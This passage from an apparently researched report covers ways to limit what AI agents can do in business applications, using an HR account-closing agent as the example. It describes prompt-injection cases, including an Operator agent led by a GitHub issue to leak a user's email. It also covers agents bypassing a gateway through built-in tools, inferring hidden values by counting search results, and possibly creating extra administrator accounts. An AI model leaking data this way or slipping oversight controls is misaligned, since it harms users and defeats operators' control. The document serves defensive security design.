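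The gateway permits, denies or defers each request. It denies requests by default, and only a rule in the owner policy can make one eligible to proceed. If the gateway defers a request, it sends nothing to the application until a person decides through a channel that the agent can't reach. Here the gateway permits the request.

Next the gateway adds a condition to the request that each account must be on the leavers' list, and sets a maximum of ten records. It then sends the request to the application with the Administrator credential. If the application can't search by that condition, the gateway can apply it to the response instead.

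When the response arrives, the gateway discards any record the rules exclude. It then removes fields the agent doesn't need, such as course results and the free-text part of the profile, and masks anything in the remaining text that looks like a password. The agent receives the name, account number and status of five leavers. If one of them has hidden an instruction in their profile, the instruction doesn't reach the model. Neither of the application's two roles could provide this protection, because an Administrator can see every field.

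If the gateway denies a request, the agent gets a general failure message. The message doesn't name the rule that blocked the request, so it doesn't help the agent find a way around that rule.

### Why the agent policy can't add permissions

Different people may write the two policies. The head of HR systems might be responsible for the owner policy, while a developer writes the policy for the new agent. Millstone and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a mistake by the developer can't give the agent more access than the owner policy allows.

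Let S be the owner policy, P the agent policy and C the credential. Let R(S) be the set of exchanges that the owner policy allows on its own, and R(S, P) the set that the two policies allow together. An exchange includes both the operation and the data that comes back. The result is that

R(S, P) ⊆ R(S)

and every exchange that takes place belongs to R(C) ∩ R(S, P), so the credential remains an outer limit.

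The proof depends on the gateway taking the stricter of the two values at each step when it combines the rules. Deny is stricter than defer, and defer is stricter than permit. If the owner policy allows 100 records and the agent policy allows 10, the limit is 10. If the owner policy allows the fields "name", "status" and "department", and the agent policy lists "name", "status" and "course results", the agent gets only "name" and "status". Taking the smaller number or the overlap of two lists can never produce more than the owner policy allowed. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result.

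The owner can still widen the owner policy by accident. A request needs only one matching permission in that policy, unless another rule forbids it, so one extra permission could give every agent more access.

The proof also depends on several conditions:

- The platform must identify the agent reliably, and every request and response must pass through the gateway. An agent that could shed its identity would escape its own policy and gain everything the owner policy allows.
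- The rules, and the information they rely on, must not change while the gateway is deciding on a request.
- The gateway must combine search conditions correctly. Suppose the agent requests accounts "in Sales or in Finance" and the gateway adds "and on the leavers' list". Without brackets, many query languages would return everyone in Sales, plus the leavers in Finance. The gateway has to refuse any search that it can't combine safely.
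- When the gateway removes a field from an update, the application must leave the stored value alone. Some applications might treat the missing field as an instruction to erase it.
- If a person approves a deferred request, the gateway must send exactly the request that the person saw, and send it only once.

The training application's vendor controls some of these details, so the company would have to test them. The proof also does not show whether the owner policy is sensible, and a gateway will enforce a policy that grants too much access as reliably as any other.

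### Rules for closing accounts

In plain language, the company's rules for the agent could be:

1. The agent may look up accounts and deactivate accounts, and may do nothing else.
2. It may do this only for accounts on this week's leavers' list, which the gateway reads from the HR system.
3. It may deactivate at most 10 accounts a week.

When the list has five names, the first two rules cut the operation-account pairs available to the agent from 320,000 to the 10 that the task requires. The first rule blocks a request to make someone an Administrator, and the second blocks a request to deactivate the finance director. Because these rules run in ordinary code instead of being written into the agent's instructions, a persuasive sentence in a profile has no effect on them.

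The rules don't help much if the list itself is wrong. If it names eight current employees, all eight will be locked out, just as with written instructions. If it contains 400 wrong names, the agent can look up all 400 people and deactivate any ten of them each week. Unless someone corrects the list, all 400 accounts could be deactivated after 40 weeks. The third rule slows the damage and gives people time to complain, but doesn't prevent it.

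Anyone who can edit the leavers' list can now get an account closed, so the company has to control who edits it. The list should also identify people by account number, since two employees may have the same name.

A correct list can be too strict. Someone dismissed on Wednesday won't be on a list that HR produced on Monday, so the agent can't close that person's account. Kodathala found a similar problem in a set of simulated banking tasks, where the gateway allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven calls that the agents made for the attacker, but also a legitimate first payment to someone new. Blocking that payment reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%, so there were apparently only five such tasks. Neither of the two models had let an attack succeed without the gateway, so the gateway had no measurable benefit on this test.

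The weekly maximum is harder to enforce than the other rules because the gateway has to keep a record of earlier requests. If the agent has deactivated nine accounts and sends two more requests at the same moment, a gateway that checks both before recording either will allow an eleventh deactivation. The rule also has to define "a week". If the count restarts every Monday, the agent can deactivate ten accounts on Sunday and ten more the next day.

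Kodathala's gateway can limit how often agents use each tool in a fixed period, which would nearly be enough here. The released version of OBPE has no limits based on past requests. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified two main unresolved gaps: limits on the cumulative effect of an agent's actions, and enforcement while the agent is running.

### The OBPE trial

Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version of OBPE with simulated copies of Jira (work tracking) and ServiceNow (IT support). They used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote 71 tasks and ran each one three times under each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials.

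In the main comparison, all the agents had a prompt with six rules about handling data, and half the agents also worked through the gateway. The main measure of security was whether any of three failures appeared in the recorded exchanges. To measure usefulness, a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the agent had done what the user asked. A trial was "safe-useful" if the agent did the permitted work, used the expected tools, had none of the three failures and didn't reveal a protected fact by paraphrasing it.

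| Measure | Prompt only | Prompt and gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three failures | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| – Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| – The final answer contained an exact protected value | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| – A forbidden change took effect | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe-useful | 22.0% | 58.9% |

These are simple averages over all trials. Some of the 71 tasks were variations on the same scenario, so Millstone and colleagues also calculated results that gave each of the 35 scenarios equal weight. The equal-weight results are the better estimates because one scenario accounted for 12 of the tasks. By that method, the gateway reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9) and increased safe-useful results by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2). With GPT-5 as the judge, the increase in safe-useful results was 19.1 points.

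The 57.6% failure rate may sound worse than it is, because an agent without the gateway failed as soon as it read a record containing protected data, even if it never used or repeated the data. For an agent that closes accounts, the most relevant figure is the rate of forbidden changes, which fell from 5.5% to zero with the gateway.

The prompt's rules affected what the agents told users much more than what they read or did. Without the rules or the gateway, agents revealed an exact protected value in 27.5% of trials. Adding the rules reduced this to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, down from 55.1%. Using a second model to review the agent's messages had the same weakness, because the review took place only after the agent had read the data or made the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still failed in 58.6% of trials with this reviewer.

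Much of the fall in task fulfilment was intended. The policies were supposed to deny 10 of the 71 tasks and defer two others, and the judge counted all 12 as unfulfilled. With the gateway, agents fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which it was supposed to alter the request or response, and 90.0% of the five it was supposed to leave unchanged. Five tasks are too few to show how often a gateway would interfere with ordinary work.

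The study also measured how much each group of gateway controls helped. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only the controls on operations and whole records, 46.7% of trials had no failure. Also removing protected fields raised this to 69.4%. Masking other fields and blocking forbidden changes raised it to 88.6%, and masking secrets in the remaining text raised it to 100%. A gateway that checks only requests would therefore have missed many failures.

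### What still leaked

In four of the 1,065 trials with the full gateway, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that the model had never received. The agent had worked it out from the person's name and the company's usual address format. A gateway that removes a value from a response can't stop a model from guessing it. Two of the four trials account for the whole 0.2% failure rate in the main comparison.

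Another agent learned parts of hidden email addresses by counting search results. The gateway hid the email field but still let the agent search by it. The agent searched for addresses containing "@partner" and got two matches, then for "yara" and "singh" and got one match each. None of the three recorded failures covers this kind of leak, so the main measure counted the trial as a success. The gateway could refuse searches on hidden fields, but its own rules sometimes need to search them, so it would have to tell which search conditions came from its rules and which the agent chose.

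### How much weight the trial can bear

Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda Data, which has its own production version of OBPE, and they designed the tasks, the rules and the scoring. They released the code and transcripts, so others can check the results. They also reported that in 116 trials of the main comparison, the simulated applications mishandled a search after the gateway had added its conditions. In 65 of these, the search became too broad, which the condition about combining searches is meant to prevent. When all 116 trials were left out, failures fell by 40.5 points instead of 41.2.

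In 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker who could adapt by rephrasing its request for up to 15 turns. It caused a failure in 74.9% of completed runs without the gateway and 0.9% with it. But this attacker didn't know the gateway's rules and didn't look for errors in how the gateway translated requests.

The trial is good evidence that a gateway can enforce correct rules with any of the four models. It doesn't show that a company will write correct rules, or that a real application will behave like the simulated ones. It also didn't test limits over time, so it has no result for a rule like the weekly maximum.

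### Where the rules come from

People can write the rules for a job that repeats every week. The agent that closes accounts needs only three rules, and the company can test them with an account that is on the list, one that isn't, and an eleventh request. Longer policies are harder to check. According to *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), it is difficult to be sure that even simple policies allow only what their author intended.

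Software can also learn rules from examples. *AgentGuardian* (2026) monitors an agent doing harmless work during a trial period and derives rules from what it does. This saves effort, but the rules then include the agent's mistakes. With smaller models, errors in the agents' plans led to worse rules. If the training agent exported the whole staff list during the trial, the resulting rules might allow it to keep doing so.

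**Calculating the smallest set of scopes**

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use a solver, a program that finds the best answer to a mathematical problem. The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. MiniScope looks up which of the application's scopes would allow each call and chooses the cheapest combination that covers them all. In symbols, it minimises

cost(1)·x₁ + cost(2)·x₂ + …

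where each x is 1 if the solver chooses that scope and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of a scope is the number of calls it allows. The user then approves or refuses the scopes. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and forwards only calls that the approved scopes allow.

Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models given the same information. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best answer 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models found it 20% to 34% of the time. Using the solver, they also found that some commercial products requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's connection to Gmail requested permissions that covered 50 operations, but its advertised functions needed only 32. The extra permissions would have let it modify and delete emails, although users had been told it could only read them.

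The solver can choose only from the scopes that the application offers. If the training application had the "Account Closer" role, the solver would choose it, at a cost of 2. With only Users and Administrators, it would correctly calculate that the agent needs the Administrator role, at a cost of 80. Zhu and colleagues suggest an extension that limits individual operations and arguments, and a company with coarse roles would need this extension most.

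MiniScope also finds the smallest set of permissions for the agent's plan, which may not match the user's task. If an email causes the agent to add a deletion to its plan, MiniScope will include permission to delete, and the user has to notice the extra permission.

**Deriving the limits from the task**

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, start from the user's request instead. They argue that finer scopes can't solve the problem, because the right limit often depends on a value that nobody knows yet. Their system, PAuth, handles a request such as "if the balance of my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account" in four steps:

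1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent can't change it.
2. Each bank uses a language model to translate the text into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the exact call that the bank should expect. Chase, for example, should expect a payment to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four.
3. The agent requests the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature, so the agent can't alter the figure.
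4. The agent requests a payment of $300, and Chase accepts it because the amount and the recipient match. If the agent requests $301, or a different recipient, Chase refers the payment to the user.

The language model in the second step doesn't read emails, web pages or anything else an attacker could have written. It can still mistranslate the request, but a mistake will usually block a legitimate call rather than allow a harmful one, because a harmful call would have to match the mistaken program exactly.

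Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all 634 calls. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without interruption, and the other 29 went back to the user because they were vague or referred to something in a file. After the researchers rewrote those 29 with all the details, every task ran. The result is impressive for precise requests, though people often leave out details.

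PAuth requires either changes to the application or a gateway, meaning a trusted program that holds the tokens and does the checking. It would also need some adaptation for the weekly job, because the programs it generates can't contain loops. A request to close the accounts of "this week's leavers" would probably have to name each leaver.

Limits derived from a task complement standing rules. Sharma and colleagues point out that an agent with a $500 spending limit isn't entitled to pay $499 when the user has told it to pay $100. Likewise, an agent allowed to close up to ten accounts a week shouldn't close ten when five people have left.

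### Can a language model write the rules?

A company with hundreds of tasks might want a language model to turn its written policies into rules that a gateway can enforce. The main objection is that models write rules that look right but are wrong. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) tested this with Cedar, an access-rule language that OBPE also uses. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar in 97.9% and 100% of 375 scenarios, respectively, but their rules were fully correct in only 33.6% and 30.7%.

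One requirement in the study let finance managers make payments only during business hours. The invoice also had to be approved, unless the manager was using the company's network. Someone might naturally write this exception as a separate rule that permits payments from that network. That rule would also permit payments at midnight, because it doesn't repeat the restriction to business hours. A reviewer reading the rules one at a time could easily miss the error.

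*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes similar errors in another rule language. Models drop conditions such as "for their team", or turn "the assigned nurse" into anyone who is a nurse. The equivalent error in the training application would be to turn "accounts on the leavers' list" into "accounts". With a single prompt, the model produced correct rules for 15.3% of 372 written requirements. Having the model break each requirement into parts, and adding automatic checks, raised this to 50.3%.

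These figures somewhat overstate the danger. Zhou and colleagues also count rules as incorrect if they block something that should be allowed, which is a nuisance but not a security problem. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy require the rules to pass a style check as well as tests. But many of the errors would give an agent too much power, and the rules containing them run normally.

A model can write more accurate rules when other software checks them. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses a solver to compare the model's rules with a formal version of the requirements that someone has reviewed. Any failure goes back to the model with an example of a request that the rules handle wrongly. In 200 cases with a known correct answer, the resulting rules matched that answer 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote them directly. Zhou and colleagues also trained a small model on about a thousand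 examples from one simulated organisation, and it then wrote correct rules for 243 of 256 new requirements.

Even these methods get some rules wrong, so a person still has to review the rules. Using a model to draft rules is safer than letting it decide each request, because people can inspect and test the rules before the agent starts work, and the rules don't change when the agent reads something misleading.

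### What a gateway costs

The most serious weakness is that an agent may be able to reach the application without going through the gateway. When Kodathala connected two agent products to the gateway but left on their built-in tools for running commands, reading files and opening web pages, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. Kodathala gives three remedies, from weakest to strongest. The company can use a program that checks the agent's configuration for overlapping tools. It can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Or it can keep every credential on the gateway, so that a direct request has no authority.

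The last remedy works only if the agent can't find another credential, so the company has to find and replace any Administrator keys left in scripts and files. Some services can also refuse connections that don't come from the gateway, as in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026). If an application has no API and the agent has to work through its screen, this kind of gateway has no structured requests to check.

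*Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends that the server carrying out the requests also enforce the important limits. The gateway has more information about the agent and can block a bad request earlier, but no request can bypass the server's own check. The company with the training application can't add this second check, because the application has only two roles and accepts any Administrator's request. The gateway's limits therefore hold only if the company closes the other routes to the application.

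The gateway's developers also have to work out what each operation does. The ten applications in the MiniScope study had between 32 and 247 operations each. Operations often lack a description of the data they return, and without one a gateway can't reliably remove the right fields. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source MCP servers declared the structure of their output.

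The amount of work needed to describe operations depends on how much the company wants agents to do. A gateway that blocks everything by default needs descriptions only of the operations it allows, so the training application's gateway needs two descriptions instead of 80. A gateway for every task in the company would need most of the 80.

The gateway needs maintenance after installation. If it removes only the fields on a list, any field the vendor later adds to the profile page will reach the model. Listing the fields that may pass is safer, although the agent may then lack something it needs. The vendor may also change what an operation does without changing its name. Somebody has to be responsible for the rules and descriptions, and test them after each update. Running the gateway adds little delay. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds for each decision, and MiniScope made tasks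 about 1% to 6% slower.

The gateway also holds the Administrator credential, which still allows all 320,000 operation-account pairs. As Kodathala acknowledges, an attacker who takes over the gateway defeats the whole design. An error in the gateway's code can also make it a confused deputy, by letting the agent use the credential for something the rules were meant to forbid.

Even so, the credential is usually safer in the gateway than with the agent. A gateway of this kind doesn't follow instructions in profiles, and its code is short enough to review. The risk grows when a company puts the administrator credentials for 20 applications in one gateway, since a single break-in would expose all of them. Separate gateways would limit the damage but give the company more programs to maintain.

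## What if the agent works through the screen?

A gateway can apply its rules only if each request specifies an operation and an account. Some applications have no API, or have one that lacks the operations a company needs. The company may then use a computer-use agent, which operates software through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The agent looks at a screenshot or a list of the buttons and boxes on the screen, chooses where to click or what to type, and looks again to see what happened.

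*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent that works through the screen can use any application that has one, including old applications with no interface for other software. But the agent is slow, because the model has to choose every click, and it often fails at long tasks. For least privilege, the bigger problem is that nobody can tell from a click alone what it will do.

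### A click and its effect

Suppose the training application has no API, so the agent deactivates accounts through the application's web pages. It deactivates account 2117 by clicking 612 pixels from the left of the screen and 340 from the top. If someone has sorted the list differently, the same click may deactivate the finance director's account, and on another page it may export everyone's records.

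Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) call this a semantic gap in *ceLLMate*. They argue that a rule letting an agent click only at certain positions makes no sense, because a click's effect depends on the website, its current state and the screen's resolution. Forbidding particular sequences of clicks doesn't work either, since an agent can usually reach the same page in many ways.

Even a button's label may not be enough to judge a click, because an Administrator might press the same "Save" button to correct someone's phone number or to make that person an Administrator. A useful check therefore has to determine what the click will do in the application.

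### What the agent inherits

An agent that uses a person's browser gets all of that person's open sessions, including those on sites unrelated to the task. As *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) notes, browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading another site's pages. That rule doesn't restrict an agent, which can read a page on one site and then act on another, just as the user can.

Meng and colleagues describe an attack on Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a browser. The user asked it to investigate a GitHub issue, where anyone could post. Text in the issue led the agent to copy the user's private email address from Hacker News, a discussion site, and send it to the attacker. The task didn't involve Hacker News, but the agent could read the address because the browser was logged in to the user's account there.

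On an ordinary desktop, the agent may inherit much more. Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026), in *TClone*, list saved keys, API tokens, personal files and access to internal services. They measured how much of the available access agents used on tasks from OSWorld, a set of tests involving browsers, office programs and other desktop software. The agents used roughly a quarter of the more than 400 kinds of system call, which are requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file. They used a tiny fraction of the more than 100,000 files. People doing the same tasks also used only a small part of what was available.

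TClone makes copies of a running desktop for agents to work in. It can record which system calls, files and devices an application uses while a person operates it, and the operating system then restricts the agent's copy to those. The recordings are incomplete because agents also use scripts and automation tools that people don't. Tasks such as installing software need separate rules because the access they require varies too much to set limits this way.

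These limits apply to the computer, not to the training application's roles. The operating system can't distinguish deactivating a departing employee's account from deactivating the finance director's, because in both cases the browser sends data over the network. Restricting file access can keep the agent from reading an Administrator key in a colleague's script, but an agent logged in as an Administrator still has access to all 320,000 operation-account pairs.

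### CSAgent: finding the function behind the button

CSAgent, the system that Gong and colleagues built, links each button to the code it triggers. Most of the work takes place before an agent uses the application:

1. A language model reads the application's source code and looks for event handlers, the pieces of code that run when someone clicks a button or changes a setting. It records which screen element belongs to each handler.
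2. An ordinary analysis program traces the other code that each handler calls, which gives a fuller account of what the button does.
3. The model classifies each function as harmless, safe under certain conditions, or dangerous. Dangerous functions require the user's explicit approval.
4. For each function that is safe only under certain conditions, the model predicts the purposes a user might have and writes rules for each purpose. Developers can review and correct these rules.

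The rules for deleting a file, for example, depend on the user's purpose. If the user wants to clear out temporary files, the file must be in a temporary folder and old enough. If the user wants to remove one particular file, the request must name that file, and the file must not be critical to the system.

When the user sets a task, a language model identifies its purpose and extracts details such as names. This happens while the agent is planning, so it adds little delay. Before each click, CSAgent finds the screen element where the agent is about to click, looks up its function and checks the rules for that purpose. The function runs only if every rule is satisfied. Otherwise CSAgent asks the user to decide or gives the agent guidance on how to continue. CSAgent checks the rules using facts from sources it treats as trusted, so an instruction hidden in a web page shouldn't affect the result.

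In the training application, the rule for the "Deactivate" button could require the account number to appear in the user's request. A click on "Reset password" would fail the check because the request has nothing to do with passwords.

Gong and colleagues prepare the rules in advance partly because models don't write them consistently. When a model wrote rules for the same functions several times, the versions had a similarity score of only about 0.76. Fixed rules give every user the same protection, and a correction applies to everyone.

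They tested CSAgent on three benchmarks and compared it with a system in which a model writes the rules while the agent is working.

| Benchmark | How the agent acts | Attacks that succeeded with CSAgent | Attacks that succeeded with rules written during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Calls to APIs | 1.97% | 4.82% |
| AgentBench | Typed commands | 0.11% | 1.00% |
| AndroidWorld | A phone's screen | 1.21% | 5.09% |

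The paper reports that CSAgent stops 99.36% of attacks overall. This is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to the worst result, and an ordinary average would be 98.9%. The AndroidWorld result is the most relevant here, but the test paired users' requests with actions that didn't match them. It therefore measured whether CSAgent could recognise a mismatch, not how often an attacker could misdirect a working agent. After one round of rule revisions, CSAgent blocked every attack in AgentBench and AndroidWorld, though those revisions followed failures on the same tests.

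On AndroidWorld, CSAgent reduced task completion by less than 5% and made tasks take less than 5% longer. AgentDojo tasks took 48% longer, and more of them failed, mainly because CSAgent blocked actions that depended on emails or web pages. The paper gives an average delay of 6.83%, but an ordinary average over the three benchmarks would be at least 16%.

The need for source code is a bigger obstacle than the delay. A vendor could analyse its own application and supply the rules with it, but a customer can't analyse a closed application this way. CSAgent also runs as a service in the operating system, which has to identify the element at each position on the screen.

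### One effect, several routes

Even a perfect check on clicks covers only the screen. Many agents can also type commands, run scripts and call APIs, and they may be able to make the same change in several of these ways. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, propose attaching permission to the change itself, such as giving one person read access to one repository, so that the decision is the same whichever interface the agent uses.

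Their design starts from the places where an application stores changes and lists every route to them. All the routes must pass through the same checkpoint. For each route, a small program translates the request into a standard description with ten fields, including who is acting, the operation, the resource and the recipient. In the training application, a request to deactivate account 2117 would produce the same description and get the same decision whether it came from a click or a script.

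If the request is approved, the agent gets a single-use ticket that works only on the route it requested. An agent that switches from the screen to the command line needs a new ticket, because the command may have different default settings. Just before the change takes effect, the system checks that the permission is still valid and that nothing relevant has changed since it issued the ticket. If the application may have made the change but no valid receipt comes back, the system reports the outcome as unknown, because the agent might otherwise assume that the change had failed and make it again.

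The system also keeps a history, so it can refuse forbidden combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then sending it to an outsider. The restriction still applies if the agent reads the document through one interface and sends it through another.

Zhu and Wang tested the design with 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces, which gave 60 routes. The full design made the right decision in all 1,732 scenarios. A guard on the screen alone was right in 576 of them (33.3%). Applying one policy to every interface raised this to 1,440 (83.1%). The remaining 292 scenarios involved a change of route, a change in the application between approval and action, or a forbidden combination.

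A perfect score here shows that the program follows its own specification. Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios to exercise their rules, and the percentages for the weaker checks depend on how many scenarios of each kind they included. They used invented data and haven't released the code or test records. Requests from the screen also arrived as labelled forms instead of clicks at a position, so the design depends on someone first solving the problem CSAgent addresses.

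A company can't add this design to an application it doesn't control, because the final check has to sit next to where the application saves its data. The company can still list the routes, which for the training application would include the account pages, the import function, any API and any Administrator key the agent could find. Limiting the account pages does little good if the agent can use another route.

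### Checks in the browser

When an agent changes something in a web application, the browser normally has to send a request to the vendor's server. Meng and colleagues' ceLLMate is a browser extension that checks these requests instead of the clicks. For example, adding an SSH key (a login key for a server) to a GitLab account sends a request to an address ending in "ssh_keys". The "Deactivate" button in the training application might similarly send a request containing the account number. The company could then write much the same rules as for a gateway, including a limit on the number of deactivations, because ceLLMate can count requests.

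Someone first has to work out what each request does. Meng and colleagues expect website developers to publish this information, though a company's own administrators could also compile it. For GitLab, they described 51 operations by hand, with the help of its open source code. The training application's customer would have to experiment with a test account and might miss some operations. Where the list is incomplete or wrong, the agent is no more restricted than it would be without ceLLMate. The extension also doesn't check WebSocket messages, which some sites use for live updates, often in formats that outsiders can't easily interpret.

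In a test of ceLLMate on GitLab, the policy allowed only reading and writing issues. Scripts simulated an agent entirely under an attacker's control and attempted 12 attacks, such as deleting a project. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Every attack needed an operation that the policy prohibited, so the test doesn't cover harm done with permitted operations. The extension made a series of page visits 7.25% to 15% slower.

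If the company can identify the request that deactivates an account, it may not need a computer-use agent for this job. The agent could call a small tool that sends only that request, and would never have the Administrator's session. The tool might stop working when the vendor changes the site, but so might ceLLMate's rules.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) restricts what the agent can see and use on the page by covering anything it has no permission for with a dark box before it sees the page. This worked on Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's involvement. An agent with permission to read June 2026 could see that month but not July, and it couldn't use the button for saving an event. In the training application, the company could cover every account except those of this week's leavers. It could also cover the free-text part of each profile, where an employee might hide an instruction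 to the agent.

Any part of the page that the rules don't mention stays visible. If the vendor redesigns the page, a button the company had covered may reappear. Sharma and Grossman consider the upkeep of these rules their system's most significant practical limitation. They demonstrated the system on a simple game and a flight booking but didn't measure how often it fails.

The methods differ most in what the company must control:

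| Method | What it limits | What it requires | Can a customer use it on a closed web application? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAgent | The function behind each screen element | The application's source code and a service in the operating system | No, unless the vendor supplies the rules |
| Cross-interface authorization | The effect, on every listed route | Control of every route and of the place where the application saves changes | No |
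| ceLLMate | Requests from the browser | Control of the browser and a description of the requests | Yes, if someone can work out the requests |
| AC4A | Parts of the page | Control of what the agent sees and a description of the page | Yes, but a redesign can break it |
| TClone's security profiles | System calls, files and devices | A modified Linux system | Yes, but only to protect the computer |

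A vendor could avoid much of this work by giving agents their own logins. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) describes a website where users choose what each agent may access and for how long. In one test, an agent asked for an email address and a phone number, and the site returned only the email address. Customers can't make this change to a website that someone else runs.

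### What is left for a closed application

If the company can't reliably interpret the application's requests or pages, it can still restrict the environment the agent runs in. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* recommends using a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer separate from the user's own) with minimal privileges, limiting the agent to a list of permitted websites, and not giving the model access to login details. OpenAI's *Computer use* also recommends an isolated browser or virtual machine, and tells developers to keep personal files and credentials out of it.

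The advice about login details is hard to follow when the job requires an Administrator account. A staff member could log in on the agent's machine and leave the session open. The agent then wouldn't need the password and couldn't try it elsewhere, but it could still do anything an Administrator can do in the training application.

The agent should have its own account, with no single sign-on to other applications. The account would still be an Administrator, but the log would distinguish the agent's actions from employees', and the company could disable the account without locking anyone out. If the agent ran on a separate machine with no other open sessions, saved keys or personal files, instructions in a profile couldn't lead it into someone's email account.

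A list of permitted websites doesn't restrict the agent within the training application, because all 80 operations are on the same site. Blocking individual pages can help if they have separate addresses. Suppose the accounts page offers 12 of the 80 operations, and the company blocks the pages for exports, imports and results. The agent would then have 12 × 4,000 = 48,000 operation-account pairs instead of 320,000. The company would have to lock the browser's settings to keep the agent from removing the block. The 12 operations might still include resetting passwords and changing roles, and the company can't block those by page without also blocking the "Deactivate" button beside them.

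## How can damage be limited when the role stays broad?

If a company can't restrict its agent's operations through the application, a gateway or the browser, the agent will be a full Administrator. The company can still control how long the agent has that role, which copy of the data it works on, how fast it acts and whether anyone can undo what it does. These measures don't narrow the role, so an agent that is an Administrator for only five minutes can still perform any of the training application's 80 operations in that time.

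AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, advice for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends rules that let a credential work only at certain hours or from a certain network. The credential's permissions stay the same, but a thief has fewer chances to use them.

### Temporary administrator access

Temporary elevation means giving an account a more powerful role for one job and then taking that role away. In the training application, the agent could normally have a User account. A small program would change the account's role to Administrator at four o'clock on Friday and change it back five minutes later. The program needs a permanent Administrator credential to do this, but unlike the agent, it doesn't read profiles or follow instructions in them.

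Some systems can instead issue a credential that expires automatically. AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber security agencies, recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete.

Five minutes is a long time for software. At ten calls a second, the agent can make

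10 × 60 × 5 = 3,000 calls

If each call deactivates one account, the agent can lock out 3,000 of the company's 4,000 employees before its access ends. The weekly job needs only ten calls, five to look up the leavers and five to deactivate them, which take about one second in total. A 15-minute session would allow 9,000 calls, more than enough to deactivate everyone. Bulk operations are worse, since a single call can export every record.

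A short session therefore gives little protection against a mistake during the job. It doesn't help much against prompt injection either, because the agent reads employees' profiles while it is an Administrator. It does protect against someone who finds the credential later. If the role is active for five minutes a week, a stolen credential would be useless more than 99.9% of the time. The token that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file couldn't have done any harm if it had expired after the job it was created for.

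Surapani and colleagues point out that a token's lifetime can differ from the task's. If an agent with a five-minute token finishes in 20 seconds, the token still works for another 4 minutes and 40 seconds. If the application is slow, the token may expire before the task is done, and a person or program must then decide whether to renew it. One remedy is to limit the number of calls, for example to ten, as well as the time.

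The company should also check that the elevation ends. Some applications check a user's role only at login, so an open session might keep Administrator powers after the account returns to the User role. The agent could also use its five minutes to create a second Administrator account, which would remain after the agent's own Administrator role is removed. The program that removes the role should therefore close the agent's sessions and compare the list of Administrators with the list from before the job.

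### Separate copies

A company can also give the agent full access to a copy of the application. This works well for testing a new import file or model, because a mistake in the copy doesn't lock anyone out. But closing a former employee's account in the copy leaves the real account open, so the actual change still has to happen in the live application.

Copies also become out of date, so one made on Monday won't include an employee who joined on Tuesday. A copy will contain everyone's personal data unless somebody removes or disguises that data, and the copy may send real emails to employees if it is still connected to the company's mail server.

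Cost is less of an obstacle than it used to be. *BranchBench* (2026) explains that a full copy of a database duplicates all the data, which soon becomes too expensive if agents need many copies. The alternative is copy-on-write, in which the copy shares the original's data and stores only the changes. *Git4Data* (2026) lists several commercial databases that offer this kind of copy. It also notes that fast copying in PostgreSQL 18, a widely used database, works only while nobody else is using the original.

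Lightweight database copies suit agents, which can try a change on a copy, inspect the result and discard it. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon, a database company, created 20 times as many copies as people did and undid their changes 50 times as often. Keeping a change is harder, because somebody may have edited the same record in the live database in the meantime. Git4Data compares the two versions record by record to find such conflicts. Customers of a closed business application usually can't reach its database, so they can use copies only if the vendor offers them.

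A read-only copy of the data, like the one Replit introduced, is enough for jobs that only require reading. For example, an agent that reports how many people have passed the fire safety course doesn't need to change anything. The copy is usually a replica, which the database keeps updating from the original, so it may be slightly out of date.

A company could also divide the live data. If it had eight divisions of 500 people, each with its own instance of the training application, an Administrator of one instance would have 40,000 operation-account pairs (80 × 500) instead of 320,000. But the company might have to pay for eight subscriptions, combine eight reports to get company-wide figures, and create a new account whenever someone changed divisions.

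### Delayed deletion and backups

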